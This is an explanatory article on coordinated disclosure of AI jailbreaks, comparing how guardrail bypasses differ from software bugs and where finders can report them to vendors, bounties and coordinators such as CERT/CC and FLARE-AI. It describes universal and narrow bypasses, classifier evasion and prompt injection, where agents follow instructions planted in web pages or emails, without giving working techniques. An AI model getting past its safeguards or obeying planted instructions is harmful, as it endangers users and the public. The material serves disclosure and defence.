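# Reporting and fixing bypasses of AI guardrails: coordinated disclosure from first report to retraining

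## What a guardrail bypass is, and how it differs from a software bug

A guardrail bypass, usually called a jailbreak, is an input or procedure that makes an AI system give help its developer meant to block. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for working instructions for a weapon or code for breaking into a company's network. Whoever finds a bypass has to decide whom to tell and when. Software security has for decades handled that decision through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, the parties agree on a time for the fix, and publication comes afterwards. AI developers have adopted much of this procedure, but some parts suit guardrails better than others, mostly because a guardrail is a different sort of thing from a program.

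### The layers around a deployed model

A deployed model usually has several guardrails. In refusal training, the developer uses examples and feedback to train the model itself to decline prohibited requests. Safety classifiers flag or block prohibited requests and answers. They are either separate models or detectors that read the main model's internal states. Access controls determine who can use the model, and a developer may reserve the least restricted version for customers with a verified identity. In monitoring, staff and automated tools review past conversations for signs of misuse, and the developer can then close an account or strengthen another guardrail.

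*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that stacking these safeguards means a harmful request now has to get past several machine-learning systems instead of one. If refusal training failed on one attempt in a hundred and an output classifier independently missed one prohibited answer in a hundred, one attempt in ten thousand would succeed. But the failures may not be independent, because attackers have every reason to look for a single input that defeats both layers.

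An input can get past one layer of a guardrail without getting past all of them. If it defeats the refusal training but the output classifier blocks the answer, the user gets nothing, but the finder has located a weak layer. If the answer gets through and monitoring flags the conversation an hour later, the user already has the answer, but the developer at least knows about the bypass. A report has to be clear about which layers failed, as an example in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) shows. A developer may admit in a language model's documentation that the model can produce hate speech, yet present the whole system, which includes a hate-speech detector, as one that blocks it. Hate speech that reaches a user is then a known limitation of the model but a failure of the system.

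Bypasses also differ in reach. CNAS defines a universal bypass as one where the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, even in unrelated domains. An early one for ChatGPT worked for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and sexual content. A narrow bypass works for only one request or a few. Defenders have had more success against universal bypasses. In January 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported on a defence in which testers found no universal bypass in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they did find narrow ones. Three months later, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of testing. The two results involved different defences and different testers, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that a finding of no universal bypass applies only to the defence tested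 and the methods used at the time.

"Minor" describes the danger of what a bypass yields. CNAS rates this separately from reach, on a range from low-severity or already available material up to help with severe harm that would otherwise be unachievable. A bypass that produces an insult, or chemistry from a school textbook, is minor. A narrow bypass can still be serious if the one request it opens yields dangerous content. The labels also matter outside the laboratory. In June 2026 Anthropic described a reported bypass of its Claude Fable 5 model as potentially narrow, while the US Commerce Department thought it serious enough to bar foreign nationals from the model.

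### Coordinated disclosure as software security built it

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since its founding in 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) names the roles involved. The finder discovers the flaw and is usually also the reporter, who notifies the vendor. The vendor makes or maintains the product. Deployers run it and have to install the fix. A coordinator is a third party who helps the others work together, usually when a flaw affects several vendors, a vendor does not answer, or the vendor and reporter disagree about how bad the flaw is.

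When everything goes well, the vendor checks the report, acknowledges it quickly and gives a date for the patch, and the reporter agrees not to publish until that day. The wait is called the embargo. During it, the reporter may test the patch, and both sides draft an advisory, the public notice that explains the flaw and the remedy, and show each other their drafts. One of them obtains a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of security flaws that the non-profit MITRE manages, and they publish together on the agreed day. CERT/CC acknowledges that the process often goes differently. Leaks become more likely as more parties join and the embargo lengthens, a second person may find the same flaw, and evidence that attackers are already using it is a strong reason to publish sooner.

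Advocates of full disclosure reject the embargo. They would publish the details immediately, so that users can protect themselves and the vendor can't quietly shelve the report. Opponents argue that a warning without a remedy may help attackers more than users until the fix arrives. Vendors have called it "responsible" to wait, while finders have used the same word for making vendors hurry. CERT/CC prefers "coordinated" because people cannot agree on what responsible behaviour would be. The two positions are closer in practice. CERT/CC accepts that a reporter may publish when a vendor stops responding, and asks only that the vendor see a draft first. The prospect of publication also helps make vendors keep to the agreed date.

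The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure, meaning how finders and vendors report, coordinate and publish. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how a vendor handles a report internally. CERT/CC adapted ISO/IEC 30111 into a list of phases that runs from discovery to deployment of the fix.

### What changes when the defence is a trained model

A conventional software vulnerability is usually either present or absent in a given version. A language model's output, however, varies between attempts, so a bypass has a reproduction rate, the share of repeated attempts under stated conditions in which it works. If a bypass works 2% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An analyst at the vendor who tries it 50 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it work, and may close the report in good faith.

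The underlying difficulty, according to Cattell and colleagues, is that models have no distinct exploited and unexploited states, and everyone expects them to make some mistakes. Their example is a spam filter. A report that one unwanted email got through is of little use, and even thousands of such emails may only lead the vendor to update the training data, but a report that describes an easy, repeatable way round the filter is valuable. By that standard, a bypass with a decent reproduction rate is well worth reporting, since other people can repeat it. Cattell and colleagues add that some outputs are unacceptable even once, and that deciding where a given failure falls between those extremes takes case-by-case judgement.

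Guardrail bypasses also differ from software bugs in how developers repair them. A programmer can often trace a bug to particular lines of code, change them, and explain why the exploit no longer works. A trained model has no such lines to change, and the remedies that Cattell and colleagues list are retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. CNAS explains why none of these is final: a model learns from examples roughly what to refuse and what to answer, and although better examples make that boundary more precise, no model generalises perfectly.

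CERT/CC faced a version of this problem when it issued a vulnerability note about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. It warned that all such classifiers are vulnerable to inputs that an attacker has built to make them misclassify. CERT/CC had no obvious party to contact, because the algorithm's inventors had deployed nothing and it could not readily identify everyone who had built a product on the algorithm. It concluded that the usual model, in which the vendor is best placed to fix the flaw, may not suit some AI problems.

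*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which draws on a discussion among invited participants, argues that a period of secrecy benefits society mainly by encouraging effective patches, so the case for secrecy is weaker when nobody can patch the flaw. The participants reached no consensus on whether to change the framework. The argument seems right for weaknesses of a whole class of models. It is much less convincing for a particular bypass, because the vendor can train a classifier to catch that technique and its close variants, and needs some time to do so.

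AI vendors that host their own models may even be able to distribute fixes faster than some software makers. CERT/CC observes that companies running software as an online service can often get a fix to most customers quickly, whereas makers of installed software must wait for each deployer to act. A developer that hosts its own model is in the same position as the online service. A developer that has released a model for download is worse off than the maker of installed software, because people who hold copies may not want to install better guardrails.

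A bypass may also work on models from several vendors. Software companies face something like this when they share a vulnerable component, but there a list of components tells the coordinator whom to warn. Two AI developers may share no code at all and still have models that fail in the same way, and often the only means of finding out is to try. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordinated disclosure for this reason, with centres that route each report to the companies and agencies it concerns. At present the work falls on the finder. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe researchers coming to them with flaws that affected several developers and asking where to report; the answer was often several places, each with its own form. (Their phrase for such cases is "universal flaws". It means flaws that affect many systems, and a reader can easily confuse it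 with a universal bypass, which unlocks many requests and may do so on only one model.)

Hosted models change, and users often cannot tell when. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of most commercial models cannot see version numbers, that continuous retraining can shift behaviour from day to day, and that outsiders cannot reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it. When a bypass stops working, it may have been unreliable all along, or the vendor may have updated something. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, which may not identify exactly which system the reporter used. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

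Finally, tightening a guardrail tends to increase false positives, the harmless requests that every classifier sometimes blocks. Patching a memory bug ordinarily has no such drawback. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, according to CNAS, it acknowledged that it had set the safeguards cautiously and that benign requests would sometimes trigger them. A vendor may therefore agree that a reported bypass works and still decide that closing it would inconvenience too many legitimate users. That can be the right decision for a minor bypass, though in conventional software security it would look like negligence.

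### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

Much of the argument about AI disclosure depends on which of four terms applies. Longpre and colleagues collect definitions from security, safety engineering and incident reporting. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning in Longpre and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system | Any working bypass |
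| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident, in the usage of security professionals | A bypass that gives an attacker usable attack code |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident, in the usage of safety engineers | A model that states wrong drug doses, with no attacker involved |
| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | Someone uses a bypass to plan and carry out a crime |

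Whether people call a bypass a hazard or a vulnerability depends mainly on their profession. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw almost as CERT/CC defines a vulnerability, but CERT/CC refers to a *security* policy, while they also include policies on safety and other harms. The CVE programme's definition is narrower than either. As Cattell and colleagues quote it, a vulnerability must harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. A model that explains how to make a poison endangers people, but this does not obviously harm the component in any of those ways. A bypass is therefore plainly a flaw and arguably a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition, but it is doubtful that it qualifies for a CVE number.

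*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) lists jailbreaking among the categories of report that vendors' policies seldom accept (27%, compared with 45% for harmful or unsafe outputs).

### A wider kind of disclosure, or the existing one

Cattell and colleagues conclude that AI needs its own process, "coordinated flaw disclosure", which also covers bias and other harms that no attacker causes. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. They would have the vendor write down that intent and scope in an extended version of the model card, the document that developers publish to describe a model. A reporter submits sample inputs with outputs the model should not have produced. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the behaviour violates the card. If the vendor rejects the report,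 the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the vendor would not show the reporter. After acceptance, the system keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, because a problem that disappears in one version can come back in the next.

The panel is the most valuable part of the proposal. In ordinary disclosure, the paper notes, a reporter whose vendor refuses to acknowledge a flaw can only go public. When the report is a statistical claim about a hosted model, the vendor may be the only party able to check it. The reliance on the model card is weaker, because a vendor can avoid violations by promising little in the card. The paper itself describes the card for one model from the French developer Mistral as too sparse for the proposed process. It tries to fix this with a "common use" clause, which brings widespread uses into scope even if the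 vendor never listed them. The problem is smaller for bypasses than for bias, since a model's normal refusal of a request is already evidence of what its developer intended.

The scheme was also untested when they proposed it. In *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a page from AI Village, the hacker community Cattell belongs to, one of the paper's authors explains that it leaves out the drawbacks mostly for that reason, and that a public red-teaming event was to test parts of the process. The page describes the proposal as the minimum set of changes for reusing the CVE process, a more modest claim than the paper's call for a dedicated framework.

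People who would keep existing vulnerability disclosure processes for AI point to what those processes already achieve. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, credit forty years of disclosure practice with often shortening the time between discovery and repair, but argue that it must adapt to machine learning. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, recommends applying existing policies partly because too many organisations adopt AI without knowing that it has vulnerabilities. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) at the Software Engineering Institute, in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, worked through what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers like any others. Many reports about AI products concern ordinary code around the model, and a separate system would only add a second queue for those reports.

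The institute has since acted on this view by setting up a security incident response team for AI after the summer of 2023, and two of its staff presented the lessons at the 2024 RSA security conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. It now receives reports through FLARE-AI, a reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* compares the form to the platform CERT/CC runs for software flaws.

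The bluntest dissent is *Position* (2024), which calls adapting existing processes for AI security reporting "doomed to fail". That seems too strong, since the same paper says some of the shortcomings can be addressed immediately. The two camps have also begun to work together. Ghosh, who co-wrote the flaw disclosure proposal, is a lead author of FLARE-AI, and two of his co-authors there come from CERT. The system they built accepts flaws in the broad sense and passes them to existing coordinators and vendors. *Position* is more convincing about the problems it calls unresolved, including who owns a vulnerability. CERT/CC had no answer for gradient descent, and the same question arises when a bypass works on five companies' models.

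## Where to send a report

At most AI companies, the security contact is the wrong place to report a bypass, though finders usually look there first. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all keep ordinary content bypasses out of their main bug bounty or disclosure programmes. The alternatives they offer range from an open programme with published rules to an email address that may produce no reply. Before writing to anyone, the finder needs to work out whether the problem is a content bypass at all, whose guardrail failed, what kind of harm the bypass unlocks, and whether it also works on other companies' models.

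### Content bypass or conventional flaw

An AI product can have the same flaws as any other web service. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers these, including misconfigured servers and attacks that inject commands into a database, but excludes adversarial testing of the models. Reports of such flaws now go to Anthropic's bug bounty on HackerOne, a company that hosts reporting programmes for others, because Anthropic has closed its older disclosure programme there. OpenAI takes them through its own bug bounty and accepts encrypted reports of security incidents. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) puts the new top reward at nearly $172,000, for exceptional critical flaws.

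Prompt injection has features of both a bypass and a security flaw. An attacker plants text in a web page or an email, and an AI agent working for someone else reads the text and follows it as instructions. The attacker manipulates the model's behaviour, much as in a bypass, but the victim is the agent's own user, and vendors tend to treat this as a security matter. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, accepting such hijackings if they work at least half the time and either lead to a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its AI reward programme, while content violations go to separate channels. As a rough test, a reward programme will probably take a report if an outsider can turn the system against its user, but probably not if users can only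 get prohibited answers for themselves.

When a bypass turns up in a product built on another company's model, either company's guardrail may have failed. For instance, Claude is available inside the coding tool Cursor. If a request that gets past the guardrails in Cursor also works on Claude's own website, Anthropic probably needs to fix the weakness. If it works only in Cursor, the cause may be how Cursor set up the model, and it makes sense to tell both companies. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know how the reporter accessed the model, as well as the model and version, so making this comparison saves the vendor some work.

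If a bypass yields sexual material involving children, real or synthetic, possessing or submitting it may be illegal, so a reporter should not attach it to an ordinary report, whichever company made the model. Of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this, although Google's reward programme directs researchers to Google's form for illegal content.

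### The two vendors with routes for bypasses

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier vendors with any concrete route for reporting bypasses. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, has reported bypasses, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

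Anthropic's most open reporting route is for cybersecurity bypasses. Quartz (2026) reported that the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 began with a reported cyber bypass, and that Anthropic promised a new HackerOne programme when it restored the model at the start of July. The programme is now open, and Anthropic invites security researchers to submit potential cyber bypasses of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as markedly more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They may also send the same bypass to other affected vendors. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

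What counts as a cyber bypass depends on what the safety classifiers are supposed to block, and Anthropic has published a detailed list. It aims to block requests with little defensive value, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as developing exploits. It also blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, though it considers these not very concerning. A technique that gets Fable 5 to find a well-known type of bug may therefore get past a classifier without unlocking anything Anthropic worries about. These classifiers don't cover fraud without a cyber element, cheating in games or solving CAPTCHAs, so those are probably poor subjects for a report to this programme. Tricking Claude into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model,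 is definitely out of scope because Anthropic publishes those prompts itself.

It is doubtful whether the programme covers models later than Fable 5. Anthropic's announcement names only that model, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave also described the programme in August as being for Fable 5. Someone with a cyber bypass of a newer Claude model would do well to first get written confirmation that the programme's terms apply, particularly the freedom to publish.

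Anthropic invites anyone to use a public form to submit universal bypasses of Claude that draw out information related to biological threats, according to its help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (16 March 2026). The form is an exception to a central claim in Barton-Cooper and Gleave, that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report bypasses concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons directly to developers. It doesn't cover the other weapons or narrow bypasses, and the help page sets out no terms on replies or publication. Anthropic's better-known *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also seeks universal biological bypasses, but is open only to accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement.

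Everything else goes to an email address. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic directs people with jailbreaks and other safety concerns to usersafety@anthropic.com. In its bug bounty rules of 7 May 2026, it gives modelbugbounty@anthropic.com for the same purpose, and this address is the better choice because it is newer. Either way, the company asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. In the bounty rules, Anthropic also promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days, but bypasses are out of scope under those rules, so it is unclear whether the promise covers emailed bypasses.

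Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the better channel for cyber reports to outside pressure, because the government had just intervened over a cyber bypass and Anthropic needed to demonstrate a credible process. The timing fits their explanation. Another possible reason is that details of a biological bypass could be more dangerous to publish even after a fix, but that would only justify tighter limits on publication. It wouldn't explain why a narrow bypass in chemistry has to go to a general mailbox.

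OpenAI's position is harder to work out from its rules. Its Safety Bug Bounty covers agents that do harmful things, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways round account restrictions such as bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI gives as examples a model that uses rude language or returns information a search engine would easily find. A bypass that produces dangerous instructions may still qualify, because OpenAI may reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it opens a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek reports that the rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the programme, also include design flaws that let people bypass abuse protections and could lead to material harm, which makes the boundary even less clear.

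Someone with a serious content bypass of an OpenAI model could reasonably try the Safety Bug Bounty anyway, with evidence of material harm and a specific suggested fix, because the exception depends on both. Choosing the wrong bounty, safety or security, should do little harm, since OpenAI staff can move a report between them. The company's "Report Content" form is a fallback. Longpre and colleagues list it as a channel for safety incidents, but according to their comparison it offers neither anonymity nor any arrangement for coordination or public disclosure.

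OpenAI also runs private campaigns on particular harms, which researchers can use only while they are open and only for the products they cover. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications in September of that year to look for universal biological and chemical bypasses. According to Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* (2026), applications for a later campaign on GPT-5.5 ran from 23 April to 22 June 2026, and the campaign covered only Codex Desktop.

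### Vendors that send bypasses elsewhere

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) explicitly exclude bypasses and problems with model content from their disclosure programmes. Those programmes cover conventional matters such as stolen company data or access to other people's accounts. For the excluded issues, Google directs people to the feedback tools inside its products, and xAI directs them to a safety mailbox.

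It is less clear whether Microsoft accepts reports of bypasses. It has shown interest in the problem by working with Anthropic on a scale for grading the severity of cyber bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't list it among the vendors that exclude bypasses, but they don't say it has a concrete route for reporting them either. A finder with a bypass of a Microsoft product should ask the company which team handles such reports before sending any details. If another developer made the model inside the product, that developer will need a report too.

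The table gives vendors' channels as of late 2026. Where the date belongs to an outside description of the policy, it names the source.

| Channel | Accepts | Excludes or leaves out | Date of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber programme on HackerOne | Cyber bypasses of Fable 5, from anyone | Other harms; revealing the system prompt | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, public form | Universal bypasses that yield information on biological threats | Narrow bypasses; other harms | 16 March 2026 |
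| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal biological bypasses, from accepted applicants | Conventional flaws | 16 March 2026 |
| Anthropic, modelbugbounty@anthropic.com | Other bypasses and safety issues | No stated exclusions | 7 May 2026 |
| Anthropic, bug bounty | Conventional flaws in infrastructure and code | Bypasses, harmful content, hallucinations | 7 May 2026 |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, proprietary leaks, evasion of account restrictions; other flaws case by case | Jailbreaks | 25 March 2026 |
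| OpenAI, private biological campaigns | Universal bypasses of a named product, from accepted applicants | Everything else | Applications for GPT-5.5 closed 22 June 2026 |
| OpenAI, bug bounty | Conventional flaws | Safety issues, which go to the Safety Bug Bounty | Undated; rewards raised November 2026 |
| Google, AI reward programme | Three of Google's four categories of prompt attack | Content violations, which go to other channels | 2026, in Longpre and colleagues |
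| Meta, disclosure programme | Conventional flaws | Bypasses and content issues | August 2026, in Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| xAI, bug bounty | Conventional flaws | Model issues, which go to safety@x.ai | August 2026, in Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

### Whether the exclusion makes sense

Google's reason for its policy, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, is that fixing content issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which makes a disclosure programme the wrong tool. OpenAI took much the same view when it opened its first bug bounty in 2023. *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*, an unofficial copy of an article from The Verge, quotes the company as writing that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The 2026 programme's condition about discrete remediation steps seems to be left over from that argument.

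Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that the repair need not take long, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of bypasses after seeing only a few examples. Both sides can be right, because making a model resist every bypass may well take years, while a report usually concerns a single technique. If Google's argument ruled out disclosure programmes, it would also rule out Anthropic's cyber programme, which accepts the same kind of report that Google turns away. But that programme is only a few months old, and its existence doesn't show how quickly Anthropic fixes the bypasses reported to it.

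A better argument against *paying* for bypasses is that they are hard to count. Under its bug bounty rules, Anthropic pays once for vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. But a trained model has no faulty line of code to identify as the cause, so ten rewordings of a prompt might be one flaw or ten, and a vendor that paid for each could go on paying indefinitely. Vendors with many users would also receive a great many trivial reports. A vendor can deal with both problems by setting a threshold, or by accepting reports without payment, as Anthropic does for cyber, so neither problem is a good reason to have no suitable channel.

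The feedback tools Google offers as an alternative are poorly suited to reporting a bypass. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it as offensive or unsafe, or as a harmful action, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot follow up. A user can also report a legal issue and explain why the content is unlawful in their country, but the form carries a warning that Google may take no action. Both tools concern a particular response and have no place to describe the method that produced it. For a universal bypass, the method is the important part, because blocking one answer leaves all the others available.

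A dedicated mailbox lets the reporter describe the method, but it only helps if somebody reads the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a report of a universal bypass, with screenshots of several extremely harmful responses, including redacted evidence of clear, step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. By his account in Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he received only an automated response. This is one person's account of one report, and xAI may have acted on it without telling him. Still, a reporter who hears nothing more can't tell whether the vendor has fixed the problem, dismissed it or never opened the message, and so has no basis for deciding when it would be safe to publish.

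Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers may have legal reasons for such silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks creates a record that could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. As evidence that developers care about liability, they point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit it, though the company later withdrew its support. The incentive is plausible, but none of this is evidence about xAI, and an understaffed safety team would produce the same silence.

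### Several vendors, or no answer

When a bypass works on several companies' models, Anthropic asks for a separate report to each affected organisation, and it promises never to restrict reports about similar flaws in other services. Private bounties can be more restrictive, so anyone who thinks a bypass may work elsewhere should read the confidentiality terms before submitting it to one. They can instead report it to a recipient outside the vendors, which is also the natural next step when a vendor doesn't answer.

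Longpre and colleagues compared six such recipients that matter here, all of which accept reports about any company's system:

| Recipient | Takes | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with other organisations | Allows public disclosure | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| CISA | Security incidents | No | Yes | No | 18–20 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | No | Yes | No | 15 |
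| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | No | Yes | Yes | 9 |

CERT/CC is the obvious choice for an unfixed bypass that affects several vendors, because it is the only one of the six that accepts anonymous reports, coordinates with other organisations and allows publication. CISA, the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is more suitable once someone has used a bypass in an actual attack, especially on critical infrastructure. MITRE collects incidents through ATLAS, its project on attacks against AI systems.

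The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AI Incident Database are public records, and neither coordinates with other organisations in this comparison, so sending them a live bypass could expose it without helping to get it fixed. They are more useful once the vendor has dealt with the bypass and other people can learn from it, or when it has already caused harm that should be on record.

0DIN is Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in generative AI from any vendor. It keeps past bypasses and tests them on new models. After a single bypass led to the suspension of Fable 5, 0DIN claimed that it already had eleven. 0DIN made that count itself, and it has an interest in a high number because its business is collecting bypasses. It helps to find out before submitting when 0DIN will pass the report to the vendor, since the bypass will still work until the vendor can act on it.

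### FLARE-AI and the problem of many forms

Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers had not heard of the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that even more had not heard of CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. They link this lack of awareness to the number of bypasses people post on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Their study, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared twelve reporting systems: the six above, two from OpenAI, one each from Anthropic and Google, and two other monitors of AI incidents, AIAAIC and the OECD's.

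Three of the twelve allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Those eight include channels at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Some details are probably out of date. Anthropic is one of the three that allowed anonymity, but its entry appears to describe the HackerOne disclosure programme that the company has since closed.

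The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not xAI or Microsoft. People who submit reports wanted a short form, while recipients wanted a thorough one, so the resulting tool, FLARE-AI, requires only six fields and shows further questions only where they apply.

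The tool's form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the tool stops the normal submission and shows guidance on the proper authorities. For a typical unfixed bypass, the answers would be no, yes and no, and the form would then have questions about malicious use. The reporter next names the affected systems, and the tool produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. It uses the named models to list suggested recipients, which can include developers, security teams, coordinators and incident databases. The tool sends the report to the recipients the reporter chooses, through a direct software connection or an official email address. It keeps no central copy, which matters because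 a store of unfixed bypasses would be an attractive target. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves.

Sending an unfixed bypass to every address FLARE-AI suggests could put it in a public database before any vendor has responded, so it is safer to select only the affected developers and a coordinator for the first round. The tool also can't make anyone respond. A report it emails to a safety mailbox joins the same queue as one that a person sent by hand. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome FLARE-AI as a first step towards an independent clearing house, but point out that it depends on developers choosing to engage.

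Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, gets them handled faster or improves coordination, and Longpre and colleagues leave these questions to future research. The early trials provided evidence about the form's usability. Security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found before, and their comments led to changes such as clearer terms and an "unknown" option for questions they couldn't answer. Reporting rates would be the easiest effect to study, but it would be more useful to measure how often a report sent to several vendors leads to a fix at more than one of them.

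## Confidentiality, payment and legal protection

The two bounties that pay for universal biological bypasses give a researcher permission to attack a model. In return, the researcher signs a confidentiality agreement with no stated end date. A researcher who doesn't join either bounty remains free to publish, but usually has to break the vendor's terms of use to find a bypass, and may have no clear promise that the vendor won't close the account or sue.

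### The two invitation-only bounties

Anyone can apply to Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty and OpenAI's Bio Bug Bounty, but each company chooses its testers. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. Successful applicants sign the agreement and join through HackerOne, where they get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a test version of the latest model with its classifiers. To earn a reward, they need a technique that draws detailed answers across those questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal bypass, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. The maximum in 2024 was $15,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"*.

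OpenAI has changed its terms several times. In its first round, on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten of its questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had the same prizes. The April 2026 round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required one prompt that got answers to five questions from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. OpenAI dropped the $10,000 prize but could still make smaller awards for partial success.

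On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these campaigns into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI now accepts applications continuously, so people who missed the June deadline for the GPT-5.5 round can still apply.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, April 2026 round | OpenAI, since 9 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Rolling applications | Applications until 22 June, plus invitations to vetted testers | Rolling applications |
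| Target | Classifiers on the latest, most advanced model | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | GPT-5.6 (and GPT-5.5 until 27 July) |
| Test | Detailed answers across a confidential set of biological questions | One prompt, five questions, no moderation | A predefined biosafety challenge |
| Top prize | $35,000 for each novel universal bypass | $25,000 for the first success | $50,000 |
| Judge | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
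| What participants may publish | That the programme exists and that they take part | No prompts, outputs, findings or communications | A confidentiality agreement applies |

Both companies judge the entries themselves, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that participants can't see the rubrics. They also report that users of the forum Hacker News criticised the GPT-5.5 round because a participant whose entry OpenAI rejected would have no recourse. The April prize rule made this worse because only the first full success earned the $25,000. The second person to succeed could have received little or no money and still been bound to confidentiality. Anthropic pays for each novel bypass, but it decides what counts as novel.

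Anthropic's ban on disclosure covers any bypass, "even resolved ones", with no stated exception for rejected entries. Anthropic itself may use, share and publish participants' submissions indefinitely. Before joining either programme, it makes sense to ask for written answers about what happens to a rejected entry and whether the agreement covers a bypass the researcher had already found. Someone who mainly wants to publish should probably get those answers before submitting anything.

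### The case for silence, and its limits

Some confidentiality is justified. If someone posts a working universal bypass on social media, other people can use it to collect dangerous information until the vendor fixes it. The danger may last longer than with a software bug, because retraining may block the published prompt but not its variants. Participants also see the test questions and learn details of the classifiers. If these leaked, attackers would benefit and the company would need a new test.

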